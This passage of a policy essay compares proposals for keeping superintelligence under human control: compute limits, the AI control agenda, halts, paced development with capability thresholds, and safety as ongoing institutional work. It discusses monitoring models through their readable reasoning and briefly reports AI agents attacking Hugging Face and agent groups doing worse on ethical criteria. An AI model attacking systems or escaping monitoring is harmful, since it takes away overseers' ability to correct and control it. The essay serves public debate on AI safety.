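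Aguirre wants hard limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI systems, and these limits could be partly built into the chips. The limit on running them would keep a system from thinking too fast, which would help the executive whose company works fifty times as fast as she does. He also wants developers to be strictly liable for any harm done by systems that combine autonomy, generality and superior intelligence. Liability could encourage developers to build safer systems, but it is a poor deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue it after human extinction.

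### Stopping where control would fail

Under the AI control agenda, developers would need safeguards that had survived serious attempts to break them, and a plan for using the controlled systems to do safety research, before an intelligence explosion began. They would also need to be able to stop before their systems became too capable to control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want developers to hold off on building wildly superintelligent systems while weaker ones can solve the most critical problems. This is advice on using the safeguards, however, and the safeguards themselves don't make a company or its competitors follow it.

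For example, suppose that early systems have a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if they don't, there is a 30 percent chance that someone goes past the limit anyway, which ends in catastrophe half the time. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 18 percent. Better safeguards that cut the risk from early systems from 4 to 1 percent would reduce the total only to about 16 percent. Cutting the chance that someone goes past the limit from 30 to 10 percent would reduce it to about 9 percent.

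People would also have to arrange the stop in advance. If AI had made capability research ten times as fast, then in the three months a government took to agree on a halt, research would advance as far as it once did in two and a half years. In the earlier invented example, uncontrollable systems were only three years of progress away.

Scher and colleagues think this plan stops too late. Once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments also have to monitor how people run the system, which is far more intrusive. The system could also discover more efficient algorithms, which would weaken the limits on hardware. They would halt before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. They think it unlikely that early systems will be aligned, or that people will get useful work out of misaligned ones,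 and they doubt anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

A defender of the control agenda could agree with all of this and still want the safeguards in case the halt never happens. That is a good reason to fund control research, but not to build early transformative AI before competitors would. A developer who uses it to justify building first has assumed that a halt will fail.

### Developing at a deliberate pace

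In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought more capable agents that behaved the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

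According to The Indian Express, he proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent this.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

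Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. To get a year or two, the democracies would need a larger lead or China's cooperation. Amodei's plan therefore relies heavily on export controls, although they may make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Washington and Beijing did later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

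OpenAI's Sam Altman immediately supported pacing, and went further in November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes his post saying that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should limit progress in AI. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, since they accept that such a system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable.

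Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that the company wants other leading developers to make the same commitment. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders warned against trying to stop superintelligence.

OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people in the abilities that matter for control. Language models could predict the next word better than people long before they could do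 much research. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry most about skills such as hacking and persuasion, which OpenAI would have to measure separately.

The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. Brockman expects this to get harder as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The control agenda depends heavily on readable reasoning, so if OpenAI kept to the monitoring standard, the first threshold could work as the agenda's stopping point. But OpenAI and its competitors haven't yet agreed on how well people must be able to monitor a model, or on who decides whether they can.

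### What the companies have done so far

According to Anews, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and says it lost ground to competitors as a result. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company has also pushed back training of that model from November to January and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

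The 14-day wait would matter more as research sped up. It would lengthen a 60-day round of improvement by about a quarter and double the length of a 14-day round. It would also limit Anthropic to 26 rounds a year, however fast the models worked. But the wait applies only to new models, so Anthropic could still make rapid progress with the models it already uses.

Six weeks is also short compared with the almost 11 months that the time condition required in the invented example. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. At that pace, even if all work stopped for six weeks, the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace. Both companies also kept releasing stronger models, with Anthropic releasing Claude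 Fable 5.2 in November and OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

Critics doubt that the companies should be setting the pace. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's safety practices are far from good enough, so encouraging competitors to copy them achieves little if it also encourages those competitors to race.

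Amodei partly answers Karpf in his second essay by proposing laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. These laws would take the final decision away from the companies. They would address thezvi's objection only if legislators set a higher standard than the companies set for themselves.

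### Safety as a task without an end

Großmann thinks people who want to halt AI until someone solves alignment are waiting for something that may never happen. People want different things from AI, their wants change over time, and the systems may change them too. Aligned systems can also behave badly together. He cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although all the agents used models trained to follow the same principles.

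He therefore treats safety as something people have to keep working on. They should monitor how AI affects society after its release, prepare institutions to respond quickly, make sure someone is responsible for every AI agent, and repeatedly reconsider which uses to restrict. On this view, nobody ever finishes preparing for an intelligence explosion. A reasonable test would be whether institutions can notice and repair failures faster than the failures spread.

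This works well for harm that people can repair. If AI agents flood a government office with applications, officials and developers can fix the problem together, as Großmann suggests. It doesn't work if a single failure leaves nobody able to repair anything. Großmann stresses that rare failures add up over many uses, so even a tiny chance of irreversible disaster per use could be too high.

Großmann replies to a similar objection by saying that people can't always identify catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes can have large, unforeseen effects. That is true, but it is a reason to stay well away from systems that could cause an irreversible disaster. He could add this as a permanent restriction without giving up anything else in his position. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they continually work on safety but still put the reactor inside a containment building.

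Scher and colleagues also doubt that people could adapt fast enough. Defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, for instance, but AI will probably be able to attack them before then. A good defence against some weapons, such as biological ones, may never be feasible.

Scher and colleagues would keep a monitored project and strong controls after lifting a halt, and they want governments to use the time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Großmann's criticism of a halt is fair if its supporters think they could relax once alignment was solved, but it doesn't fit this proposal. A halt could also give Großmann's institutions more time to adapt.

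### Where the positions agree and disagree

| Position | When may someone build superintelligence? | What may developers build in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| Control is impossible | Never | Systems that people can control |
| Halt until control is ready | After years of success in alignment research and a scientific consensus | Narrow tools, and general models below a strict limit on training |
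| AI control agenda | When alignment or a much better understanding of models makes it safe | Early transformative AI under tested safeguards |
| Deliberate pace | When developers have shown adequate safeguards at every threshold | More capable models, one threshold at a time |
| Safety as a continuing task | No single test could settle this | Systems whose uses people keep reassessing |

People who hold almost any of these positions have a reason to support some of the same measures now. Inspectors who can count chips would help enforce a ban, a temporary halt or a limit on the speed of development. Evaluators inside the companies could check control safeguards and report research that broke an agreement. Developers who want to stop at the most capable systems they can control need everyone else to stop there too, so they have as much reason as MIRI to want a treaty ready.

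The positions differ most on whether to build early transformative AI. Supporters of the control agenda need it to do safety research, and Amodei and Altman want to keep developing more capable models. MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds it. The disagreement depends mainly on how dangerous the early systems would be, how much they would help, and whether people could stop afterwards, so a proof that superintelligence is controllable or uncontrollable wouldn't settle it.

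They also disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators spend a month on a new model and can't determine whether its safeguards would hold. Scher and colleagues would set the limit low enough that nobody would train such a model. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer must demonstrate adequate safeguards, so it should also stop. But a company that expects a competitor to train a similar model next month has a strong reason to decide that its evidence is good enough.

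The aim of remaining in control also leaves open what people should do once they have aligned a superintelligence. In *AI #197* (thezvi), the blogger welcomes the growing opposition to a handover but points out that opposing one "is not a plan". Once a superintelligence exists, there will be strong pressure to let it decide more and more, and he thinks every known alternative looks worse in some way. He argues that if people can't find a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one.
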